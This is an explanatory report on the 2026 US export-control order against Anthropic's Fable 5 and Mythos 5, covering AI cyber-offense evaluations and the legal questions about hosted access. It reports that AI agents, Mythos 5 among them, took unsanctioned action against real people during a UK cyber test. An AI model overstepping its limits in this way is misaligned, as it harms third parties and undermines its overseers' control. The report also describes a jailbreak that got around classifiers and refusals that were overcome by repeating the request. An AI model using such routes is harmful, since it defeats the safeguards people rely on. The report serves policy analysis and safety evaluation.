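Four days later Lutnick wrote to Brown again, ending the license requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which expressly covered deemed exports and deemed reexports. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Lutnick also announced the change on X. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Negotiation ended the dispute without Commerce having to decide how to license millions of users.

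Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. The law firm Steptoe says the other conditions included coordinating future launches with the government and reporting malicious use.

In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publication, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary security standard for the industry. Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government.

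Anthropic had also trained a new classifier (an automated filter) that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. But the filter also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic said that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

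It is unclear what would happen if Anthropic broke one of its promises. The penalties attached to the June order ended with the license requirement, but Commerce could send another is-informed letter as quickly as it sent the first. That possibility gives Anthropic a strong reason to cooperate even where its commitments are formally voluntary. On June 30, although the export controls on Mythos 5 had ended, the company was still coordinating with the government over which domestic and international partners would receive the model.

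### Kessler's account to Congress

Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 for a hearing on BIS's budget. His prepared statement did not mention Anthropic, but members asked him about the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said. He attributed the decision to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

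When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce and pointed to CAISI. A call from Amazon could have prompted CAISI's assessment without being the basis for the decision. Kessler did not say what CAISI had concluded before June 12 or whether it had recommended the order. If Anthropic's description is accurate, CAISI thought even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The public record does not show whether CAISI reached that view after the order or thought the safeguards were strong but the remaining risk was still too high.

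Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review license applications, but he said that BIS does not necessarily use the same process for an is-informed letter and that interagency review was not required here. The four House members, however, had asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that ECRA requires for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler's answer about is-informed letters does not resolve that question, because Lutnick had also relied on the ECRA provision.

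Members of both parties questioned how BIS makes policy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly acts through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. But he also presented the restrictions as a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026).

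For the time being, Kessler pointed to the executive order Trump had signed on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose early users. When Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next laboratory participate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers who heard this would have reason to treat the voluntary process as close to mandatory.

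OpenAI had already limited a release in a similar way, at the government's request but without a known export order. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners after sharing their names with officials. The company described this as a short-term step toward wider release.

No similar letter to Anthropic or another developer about a later model appears to have become public. BIS sends these letters privately, so one could have gone unreported. The public learned of the June order within hours mainly because Anthropic announced it and switched off a product that people were using.

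## The cyberattack capabilities that prompted the order

Defenders of the June 2026 order described the capabilities that prompted it as a cyber weapon, while Anthropic described them as routine debugging. A frontier model can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and, in some tests, take over a simulated company network without human help. The case for denying foreigners access to a model depends on which of these abilities is at issue, because weaker models, including a Chinese one, already had some of them.

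### What the models can do

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes two skills that people often confuse. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, such as a line of code that would let someone corrupt a computer's memory. Exploit development means using a known weakness to make software do something unauthorized. A mild exploit crashes a program, while a severe one lets an outsider run any code on someone else's machine. Attackers especially value flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, because no patch exists for them.

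An intrusion combines these skills over many steps. The attacker gets into one computer, looks for passwords and weak points, moves to the next, and continues until he reaches his target.

Defenders do all of this too. A company has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and a working exploit, called a proof of concept, shows that the flaw is real and how urgently it needs fixing. Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April, has a low rate of false alarms, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the model's skill at writing exploits. Companies also pay for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the company's network. The security company Palo Alto Networks claimed that frontier models did a year's worth of this testing in under three weeks.

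The same answer can therefore help either side, but the defender has more work left to do. The defender must write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine, while the attacker needs only one machine that the defender has missed. A model that sped up both sides equally could still favor attackers for a while. Epoch AI expects that if Mythos-level abilities became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

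It is uncertain whether such an answer is controlled information. Rozenshtein suggests that answers which could enable cyberattacks might count as technology under the EAR, on the theory that the regulations cover equipment and software for conducting such attacks. A request to find the bugs in a program would be a hard case under that theory, because the reply would mostly explain how to fix the program.

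### The 32-step simulated attack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the best-known independent tests of these abilities. One test uses a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers in four sections. It begins after an attacker has reached the network. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model starts with no passwords and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move between machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

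In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

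AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10. It published both results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The earlier version of Mythos Preview had finished in 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. But the improvement was probably real, because the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

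AISI also tests single skills with shorter, self-contained tasks. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In February, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. AISI therefore could no longer tell how much harder a task would have to be before the model started failing.

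A simulated network of this kind is easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody monitors it, it lacks the defensive software that companies often install, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The network's designers also built in a complete attack route, which a real company would try to avoid. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

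Active defenders could make a long attack much less likely to succeed. If they had a one-in-twenty chance of catching the intruder at each step, even a model that never failed a step would get through all 32 unnoticed only about 19 percent of the time. But a real attacker could try many companies and exploit whichever proved easiest to breach. AISI's results may also understate what the models can do, because their performance was still improving when they reached the token limit.

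### Evidence on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 themselves

The order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but most of the public evidence is about Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview. One of the few published comparisons uses tasks from the security firm Irregular that require a model to carry out an operation from start to finish. Mythos 5 had a success rate of 36.7 percent, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Opus 4.8, according to figures Epoch AI took from Anthropic's launch announcement.

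Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5's classifiers sent cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so a user who asked for an exploit usually got a response from that older model, which the order did not affect. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore took very little cyber ability away from foreigners or anyone else, unless they could get around the classifiers.

Independent results for Mythos 5 are scarce. In July, AISI and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, reported that the most cyber-capable US models reached an average of 28.5 steps on "The Last Ones", and that the best had finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Their discussion of the results does not name the models. An AISI investigation that month concerned AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers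 in UK cyber test* named Mythos 5 as one of the models involved. This is evidence of how an unfiltered model may behave when given a hacking task, not of how well it can penetrate a defended network.

The evidence for a sudden jump in ability is stronger for developing exploits than for finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit development, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

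To measure vulnerability discovery, Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations. The count exceeded the 2025 average by 142 percent in April 2026 and by 262 percent in May. The increase may not be due to Mythos Preview alone, because Anthropic was also offering partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. In one of the hardest tests, on the heavily audited code library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Mozilla, however, considered the model as good as elite security researchers.

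### Whether the jailbreak was serious

David Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, but much of what they said addressed different points. Sacks based his argument on the power of the underlying model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that the jailbreak defeated the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. In a post that New Kerala (2026) quotes, he also argued that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon", so it could hardly deny that a jailbreak that made such a weapon usable was serious.

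That conclusion follows only if the jailbreak released the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's index support Sacks's view that the unrestricted model is unusually capable, but they are not evidence of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5.

Anthropic relied on the answers in Amazon's report and gave the same work to other models. It says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code in the report.

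These tests bear directly on the dispute, but Anthropic ran them on its own behalf. The models may also have been pointed to the right piece of code, which would make a flaw easier to recognize. Anthropic's announcement does not describe the prompts or how much help each model received. Neither Amazon nor the administration appears to have published a contrary result.

Two outside experts supported Anthropic's account. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Defense Department's bug bounty program, read Amazon's report. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she said that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who had talked to technical staff involved in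 the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

Neither expert was wholly detached from the dispute. Anthropic gave Moussouris the report to get her assessment, and Stamos organized the open letter against the order, which had nearly 150 signatures by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). But the article also cites several people familiar with Amazon's concerns who said those concerns centered on proofs of concept, which fits what Moussouris described.

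The administration's strongest unanswered point is that the technique might have unlocked something else. Sources told Axios that Amazon had gained access to "portions of" Mythos that threatened national security, which would be more alarming than a few bug reports, but no public evidence shows which portions they meant. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's report that officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings were enough to raise national security concerns. Such findings can justify concern and further tests without establishing that anyone had a working weapon.

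Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Lawfare, a government safety institute had not found one either in more than 1,000 hours of testing. This makes a general failure of the safeguards less likely, though Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

After the order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on added capability if Anthropic's tests are right, and low on breadth based on the published description. It might score higher on discoverability, since Anthropic's officials told the government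 that it was relatively simple. A simple jailbreak can look alarming as a sign of weak safeguards even if an attacker would gain little from it.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was right that the answers in Amazon's report were available elsewhere. Sacks's stronger claim, that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, is supported publicly only by statements from officials and unnamed sources, though the government may have had evidence that it did not release. The government's complaint that Anthropic responded too casually is a separate issue, since Anthropic could have been right about the report and still too slow to investigate it.

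After the fix, Fable 5 still had the ability that worried officials. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the model can still identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that the new classifier only detects the request and reroutes it. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the new classifier did block more harmless requests. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, but relaxed them to permit work on vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at identifying flaws but substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them. This suggests that Anthropic now considered it more important to restrict exploiting flaws than identifying them.

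### Whether Mythos was in a class of its own

An administration official told Axios in June that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos. Critics replied that GPT-5.5 was about as capable and already on sale. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) had made that comparison on April 30, when AISI published its GPT-5.5 results. On AISI's harder single-skill tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6 percent, but the difference was within the margin of error.

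Both sides had some support, partly because they may have been discussing different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5, but that the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much better at developing exploits. The April version completed AISI's network in 6 of 10 attempts. The official could therefore reasonably distinguish unrestricted Mythos from GPT-5.5. That distinction does not justify treating the public Fable 5 like unrestricted Mythos, because Opus 4.8 produced most of Fable 5's cyber answers.

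Test results can also overstate what the public gets from these models. For their July comparison, CAISI and AISI switched off the system-level safeguards on closed American models to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers of OpenAI or Anthropic would encounter refusals and filters.

By September, Mythos 5 was no longer clearly ahead of other models. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 met or exceeded its cyber performance in Anthropic's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rated the GPT-5.6 models "High" for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the first of its models to reach that level. These ratings are OpenAI's own and don't correspond to an export-control category. But if the June order rested on a capability threshold that only Mythos had passed, officials would soon have had to decide whether the same threshold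 applied to Astra.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Foreign governments' hackers have already used hosted American models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it labeled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used a commercially available model and custom scaffolding to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets, according to Anthropic's account as summarized in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from RUSI, a British defense and security institute.

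Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, breaks a job into pieces and passes results from one piece to the next. People had to build or adapt it for the campaign. RUSI stresses the importance of such software and of the operators' skill, so the campaign is poor evidence of what an untrained person could do by typing requests into a chatbot.

The claim about automation warrants caution. It comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing both that the dangers it warns about are real and that it can catch intruders. The share of an operation that a model performed also depends on how one counts, because a model may make thousands of routine checks while a person makes the few decisions that matter, such as whom to attack and what to steal. The figure of thirty is the number of targets, not the number of successful break-ins.

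The campaign still matters for export policy because it took place before Mythos existed. Skilled operators did not need an exceptional model to automate much of their work. A license requirement on Mythos 5 would not have kept them from the commercial model they used.

A formal ban on foreign access also might not stop such a group. Axios reported that Anthropic was already preventing access by foreign adversaries before the order. Hackers willing to break into thirty organizations would presumably also give false information when registering. A ban mainly affects users who obey it, such as a bank in Toronto or a researcher in Seoul, though it gives the provider a stronger reason to look for those who don't.

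Hosted access helps investigators because the provider can monitor accounts, ban users and improve its filters after an attack. None of these measures works reliably once a hacker has a model's weights on his own computer. If a ban drove a group from a hosted American model to a downloadable Chinese one of similar ability, the attacks might continue with less chance of anyone noticing.

### How close the Chinese models are

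In July 2026, AISI compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with older American ones to see how far behind they were. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it was roughly on par with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on "The Last Ones", one of the simulated networks, where it scored below a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even at release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

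The Chinese models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can therefore make up for some of a weaker model's failures with more attempts, but not if the model cannot do a step at all. Safeguards barely hindered the tests, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI overcame the refusal by repeating the request.

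The estimate of 4 to 7 months compares the Chinese models with American models released before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that it does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump of April 2026. A test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in mid-July, gives some idea of the remaining distance. CAISI (2026) carried it out jointly with AISI:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
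|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps on "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code (of 41) | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets toward a complete exploit of each of 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser. The American score in the second row comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

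Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 averaged by Opus 4.6, a February model, which put it about five months behind on that measure. But it did not produce a single complete exploit, while the best American models managed about half. This suggests a much larger gap in the skill where Mythos made its clearest advance.

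Foreign availability therefore depends on the output. If Anthropic's tests are right, Kimi K2.7 could already reproduce the findings in Amazon's report, so denying those answers to foreigners would have protected nothing. For the hardest exploits, unrestricted Mythos 5 still had capabilities that the Chinese models AISI and CAISI tested lacked, so restricting access could have had real value.

A restriction of that kind can only delay hostile users' access to these abilities. If the old gap between closed and open-weight models held, an open-weight model with Mythos Preview's April abilities would have arrived between August and November 2026, and hostile users could have run it without monitoring or filters. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar tools. Five months is enough for a well-run company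 to find and patch many flaws, but not for a hospital or power plant to replace its old equipment.

How well defenders use that time depends on who has access. Barring foreigners from the best model also bars a British bank or a Korean telephone company whose flaws attackers may exploit later. Much of the software these companies use is also used in the United States, so a flaw left unpatched abroad can be a problem for Americans too. The June order did not distinguish these defenders from the military intelligence users it cited. It kept both from using Mythos 5 for more than two weeks, while the Chinese developers continued their work.

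## The dispute over whether using a hosted model is an export

Even if unrestricted Mythos 5 was dangerous enough to keep from hostile states, the Commerce Department needed legal authority to restrict it, and export-control law gives the department authority over exports. A customer who queries a hosted model receives an answer but no copy of the model. The main legal question about the June 2026 order is whether that exchange is an export.

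Commerce never had to defend the order in court and has not published its legal reasoning. But Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, and outside lawyers have suggested how the department might use them. The government's best case would be:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items subject to the EAR.
2. Giving a foreign person access to either model is an export of the model or, inside the United States, a release of it.
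3. The provisions in the letter allow Commerce to require a license for such exports and releases to every foreign person in the world.

The order was lawful as written only if all three claims are true. Legal commentators disagreed about how plausible this was. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework "facially plausible". The Harvard Law Review essay, written after Bloomberg published it, called the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. Chris McGuire, the former official, told Schneider it was unclear how the rules fit together to cover access through a programming interface, but there were "probably ways you could do it".

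### Whether a model is an item under the EAR

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology. An item can be subject to them without appearing on the control list. According to Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq, the military-intelligence provision in the letter covers any item subject to the EAR, so Commerce did not need a list entry for AI models. That helps its case, because its only entry for them, 4E091, covered just the weights, and BIS was not enforcing it.

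Mayer Brown says that if the models themselves were the controlled item, this was the first time Commerce had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The distinction matters because weights are a file that someone can copy and send, whereas customers use a running service that combines the weights with other software, filters and many chips. The word "models" in the EAR's definition of technology doesn't settle the question, since it dates from 1996 or earlier.

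Technology is information necessary for developing, producing or using some item, so Commerce would have to name that item to treat Fable 5 as technology. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name one.

Rozenshtein's theory about answers that enable cyberattacks makes hacking tools one candidate, but it fits a particular answer better than the whole model. A page of working exploit code may be necessary to build a particular tool, but people build hacking tools without Fable 5, and most of the model's capabilities are unrelated to them. If a general-purpose model counted as technology for everything it could help someone make, it would count as technology for nearly every item on the control list.

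The models themselves are a more natural candidate for the item. The weights of Mythos 5 are necessary to use a copy of it or to develop a modified version. On this reading, the weights are the controlled information, but customers never receive them.

The statute and the EAR's general definition of technology both use the word "necessary", although Mayer Brown also writes that the EAR use "required" instead. "Required" is a separately defined term that appears in many of the control list's technology entries, and it covers only the information peculiarly responsible for an item's reaching a controlled level of performance. This stricter term would matter if Commerce tried to fit Mythos 5 under an existing entry for cyber tools. Commerce would then have to explain which part of the model was responsible for the tool's controlled features, and nobody can easily identify the relevant parameters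 among billions.

Commerce could avoid this problem by classifying the model as software, which doesn't have to be necessary for anything else. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover executable software, so Commerce would lose its authority over foreign persons inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. It would also have trouble using the ECRA provision in the letter, because that provision concerns technologies.

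Commerce could probably show that the weights are subject to the EAR in some form, but it would still have to connect them to a customer who never receives them.

### Whether access is an export or a release

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter restricted two kinds of transaction: sending or taking the model out of the United States, and releasing it to a foreign national. When a customer in Toronto queries a model in Virginia, only the answer crosses the border. When a Canadian in Ohio queries it, nothing crosses the border, so the government has to show that the model was released to that person.

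BIS's cloud computing opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 are an obstacle in both cases, because they treat remote use as outside the EAR when the user receives no software or technology. Mayer Brown says that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website after the order. Commerce could have distinguished them, because an advisory opinion addresses particular facts and none of the three opinions concerned a frontier AI model. But it gave no public explanation, and other companies could not tell whether the published advice still applied to them.

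The government faces a more direct problem in BIS's 2016 position that potential access is not a release, because a release has to reveal technology to someone. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's replies, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

The 2016 statements count against the government whether the controlled technology is the model's weights or an answer the model might give. Someone who asks Fable 5 ten thousand questions may learn a great deal about how it behaves without learning any of its weights. If the controlled technology is an answer, a user who has not asked for it has only potential access.

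The government could reply that BIS was writing about people looking at equipment and drawings, not about a system that someone can question for months. It could add that an agency's explanation of a rule carries less weight than the rule itself. Both points are fair, but the regulation also requires an inspection to reveal technology, and hosted access does not obviously do that, however long it continues.

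The Harvard Law Review essay also compares hosted models with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes. A foreign engineer in Boston who receives a controlled program as object code can keep the file, run it and try to reconstruct the source code, which is difficult but sometimes possible. A Fable 5 user has no file and can only study the model's replies. The essay argues that if the engineer's chance of recovering the source code does not make the transfer a release, it is hard to see why a customer's chance of extracting a model's abilities should make hosted access one.

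That argument applies only inside the United States, because emailing the same program to Toronto is an export of software. The government could also argue that object code is exempt because of explicit wording in the regulation, and that no similar wording exempts hosted access. But the engineer in Boston receives a complete program, which might well count as a transfer if there were no exemption. A hosted model's customer receives no program, so BIS had less reason to write an exemption.

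The government's case is much stronger when it concerns Anthropic employees who handled the weights directly. An order limited to those employees would have avoided most of the argument about access, but it would have left Fable 5 available to the foreign customers who worried officials.

### The government's possible replies

The government could argue that each answer is itself technology. This argument avoids the problem of release, because a user plainly receives the answer. It may also be close to what Commerce intended. Mayer Brown says one narrower reading of the letter is that BIS wanted to address the models' offensive outputs rather than claim jurisdiction over AI models in general.

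The letter's wording makes that reading difficult. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the license requirement applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", not to particular answers. A requirement that covers every future answer also depends on outputs that do not yet exist, which raises the problem of potential access again. The outputs theory could support a license requirement for working exploit code, but it does not explain why a Canadian needed a license to have Fable 5 summarize a contract.

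Another reply is that a foreign laboratory can use hosted access for distillation, which means training its own model on many of the hosted model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will make this argument. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting capabilities this way, which would support the argument.

Because of distillation, keeping the weights on a server does not fully protect a model's abilities. But the distilling laboratory ends up with a new model that has different weights, so it is doubtful that the laboratory has received Fable 5's technology in the legal sense. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so at most it supports treating a large campaign of systematic querying as a release. The June order also barred users who are not copying the model, such as a lawyer in Toronto who asks twenty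 questions a day.

The government's last reply is that officials had to act before they could be sure. Dilyn Loveless, an export-control attorney, sets out this position without necessarily endorsing it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). On this view, if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the deemed export at once and settle the technical merits later, and the system worked as designed when they issued the order.

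According to Rozenshtein, if remote use is not itself an export, Commerce has to justify a ban on all foreign access as a way of preventing some controlled answers from getting out. That justification depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which the company and the government disputed. If the filters reliably blocked controlled answers, a ban on everything else would have little purpose. But if they failed often and nobody could say when, restricting the whole service might be the only way to stop the controlled answers quickly.

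In Tech Policy Press, government relations strategist Joseph Hoefer contrasts two tests for deciding when a model needs controls. Under the first, a model needs controls if it materially expands what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under the second, it needs them if it has a sensitive capability, even if other tools already provide it. Anthropic's defense that other models found the same software flaws matters only under the first test.

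Hoefer thinks the capability-based approach has more merit than critics admit, because nobody can reverse the spread of a capability, and proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may come too late. But he warns that nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could call sensitive. He also expects agencies to drift toward this approach because it is easier to administer than comparing a model with everything else available worldwide, which takes technical knowledge they may not have.

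A serious danger can justify the government in using a power quickly, but it does not make a service an export. The precautionary argument therefore helps the government most under the provisions cited in the letter, one of which expressly allows Commerce to act on a risk.

### Whether the cited provisions allowed a worldwide requirement

The military-intelligence provision allows a license requirement for "specific" exports that might be diverted to military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The June order covered every foreign person and every destination, including people who are not military-intelligence users and countries that are not of concern, such as Canada.

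Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive capabilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk. But it objects to the scope, calling the use of these grounds for a worldwide requirement, regardless of country or purpose, "without precedent". Brian Egan reached a similar conclusion in Just Security before the letter became public, noting that Commerce's semiconductor letters impose license requirements for dealings with specific counterparties.

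The government's best answer is that the provision covers diversion. A Russian intelligence officer might hide his identity and location by using a company in Dubai or a VPN that made him appear to be in Toronto, and Anthropic could not reliably tell him from an ordinary customer. If any foreign account might be his, a license requirement limited to Russia and China would be easy to evade.

This is a reasonable argument for Fable 5, which anyone with an email address could use. It is much weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations, and weaker still for Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. The same argument would justify restricting Americans, because the Russian officer could pretend to be in Ohio. Lutnick's partial exemption for Mythos 5 two weeks later suggests that a narrower order was possible, though he may not have had enough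 information to write one on June 12.

The ECRA provision on interim controls for emerging technologies fits the order's scope better because it is not limited to military-intelligence users or a short list of countries. If Fable 5 was an emerging technology, Commerce could more plausibly restrict it everywhere.

But that provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section, which includes interagency work and public notice. Commerce does not appear to have announced that it had identified these models, and no interagency review preceded the letter. The government could reasonably argue that interim controls would be useless if officials had to finish a long public process first, but that does not explain how Commerce could skip identifying the technology altogether.

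The provision allows controls on the export of a technology, so Commerce would still have to show that the models are technology and that using one is an export. Citing two provisions does not solve these problems unless at least one supports the whole order. The military-intelligence provision has a clear procedure but covers a narrow target. The ECRA provision is broader, but it requires a process that Commerce apparently did not follow.

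### Publication and free speech

A provider could also argue that export controls do not apply because the model is already public. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the EAR's exclusion for published software a "plausible out" for Anthropic. But Fable 5 looks more like a popular service than published software, because the millions of people who could use it could not download it or pass on a copy. The argument is even weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

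A related argument relies on the Berman Amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US economic sanctions. The amendment stops the President from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials", which include publications and similar works. The Harvard Law Review essay says that Fable 5 and its answers are arguably informational materials. Even if that is right, Lutnick's letter relied on ECRA, which has no such amendment. The argument would matter much more if the government tried to defend the order under IEEPA.

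The First Amendment applies whichever statute the government uses. A provider could argue that a license requirement stops it from communicating text that no one has yet judged harmful. An American customer could add that the order denied him information he had a right to receive. These arguments are strongest for ordinary answers about history or contract law, which the order blocked along with the dangerous ones.

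The government would reply that it was regulating what the model can do, not the ideas in its output. A court might accept this argument for code that breaks into a computer but find the order too broad for all other output. Hoefer says the encryption disputes of the 1990s established that the government can control intangible code. That would make it hard to argue that all software is beyond export control, but it doesn't show that the government can require a license for every answer a general-purpose model gives to a foreigner.

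### Other legal routes

Sanctions law covers services more clearly than the EAR do. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, IEEPA covers foreign-exchange transactions and dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest, and the Treasury Department's Russia sanctions already restrict certain "cloud-based services". Treasury could presumably bar an AI company from serving a sanctioned Russian firm without claiming that anyone had exported a model.

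Treasury's authority would not easily support the June order, both because of the limit on informational materials and because, according to the essay, Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. Commerce cannot simply use Treasury's authority either, because the two departments act under different statutes. The Russia sanctions show how the government writes a rule when it intends to regulate cloud services, which may even help Commerce's critics.

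The essay also considers Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American information technology. Officials might say that a model able to find those weaknesses falls within the order's purpose. But the order was designed for imports, such as foreign telecommunications equipment, and has agencies determine which countries or persons are adversaries, so it would be a poor fit for a ban on Canadian and British users.

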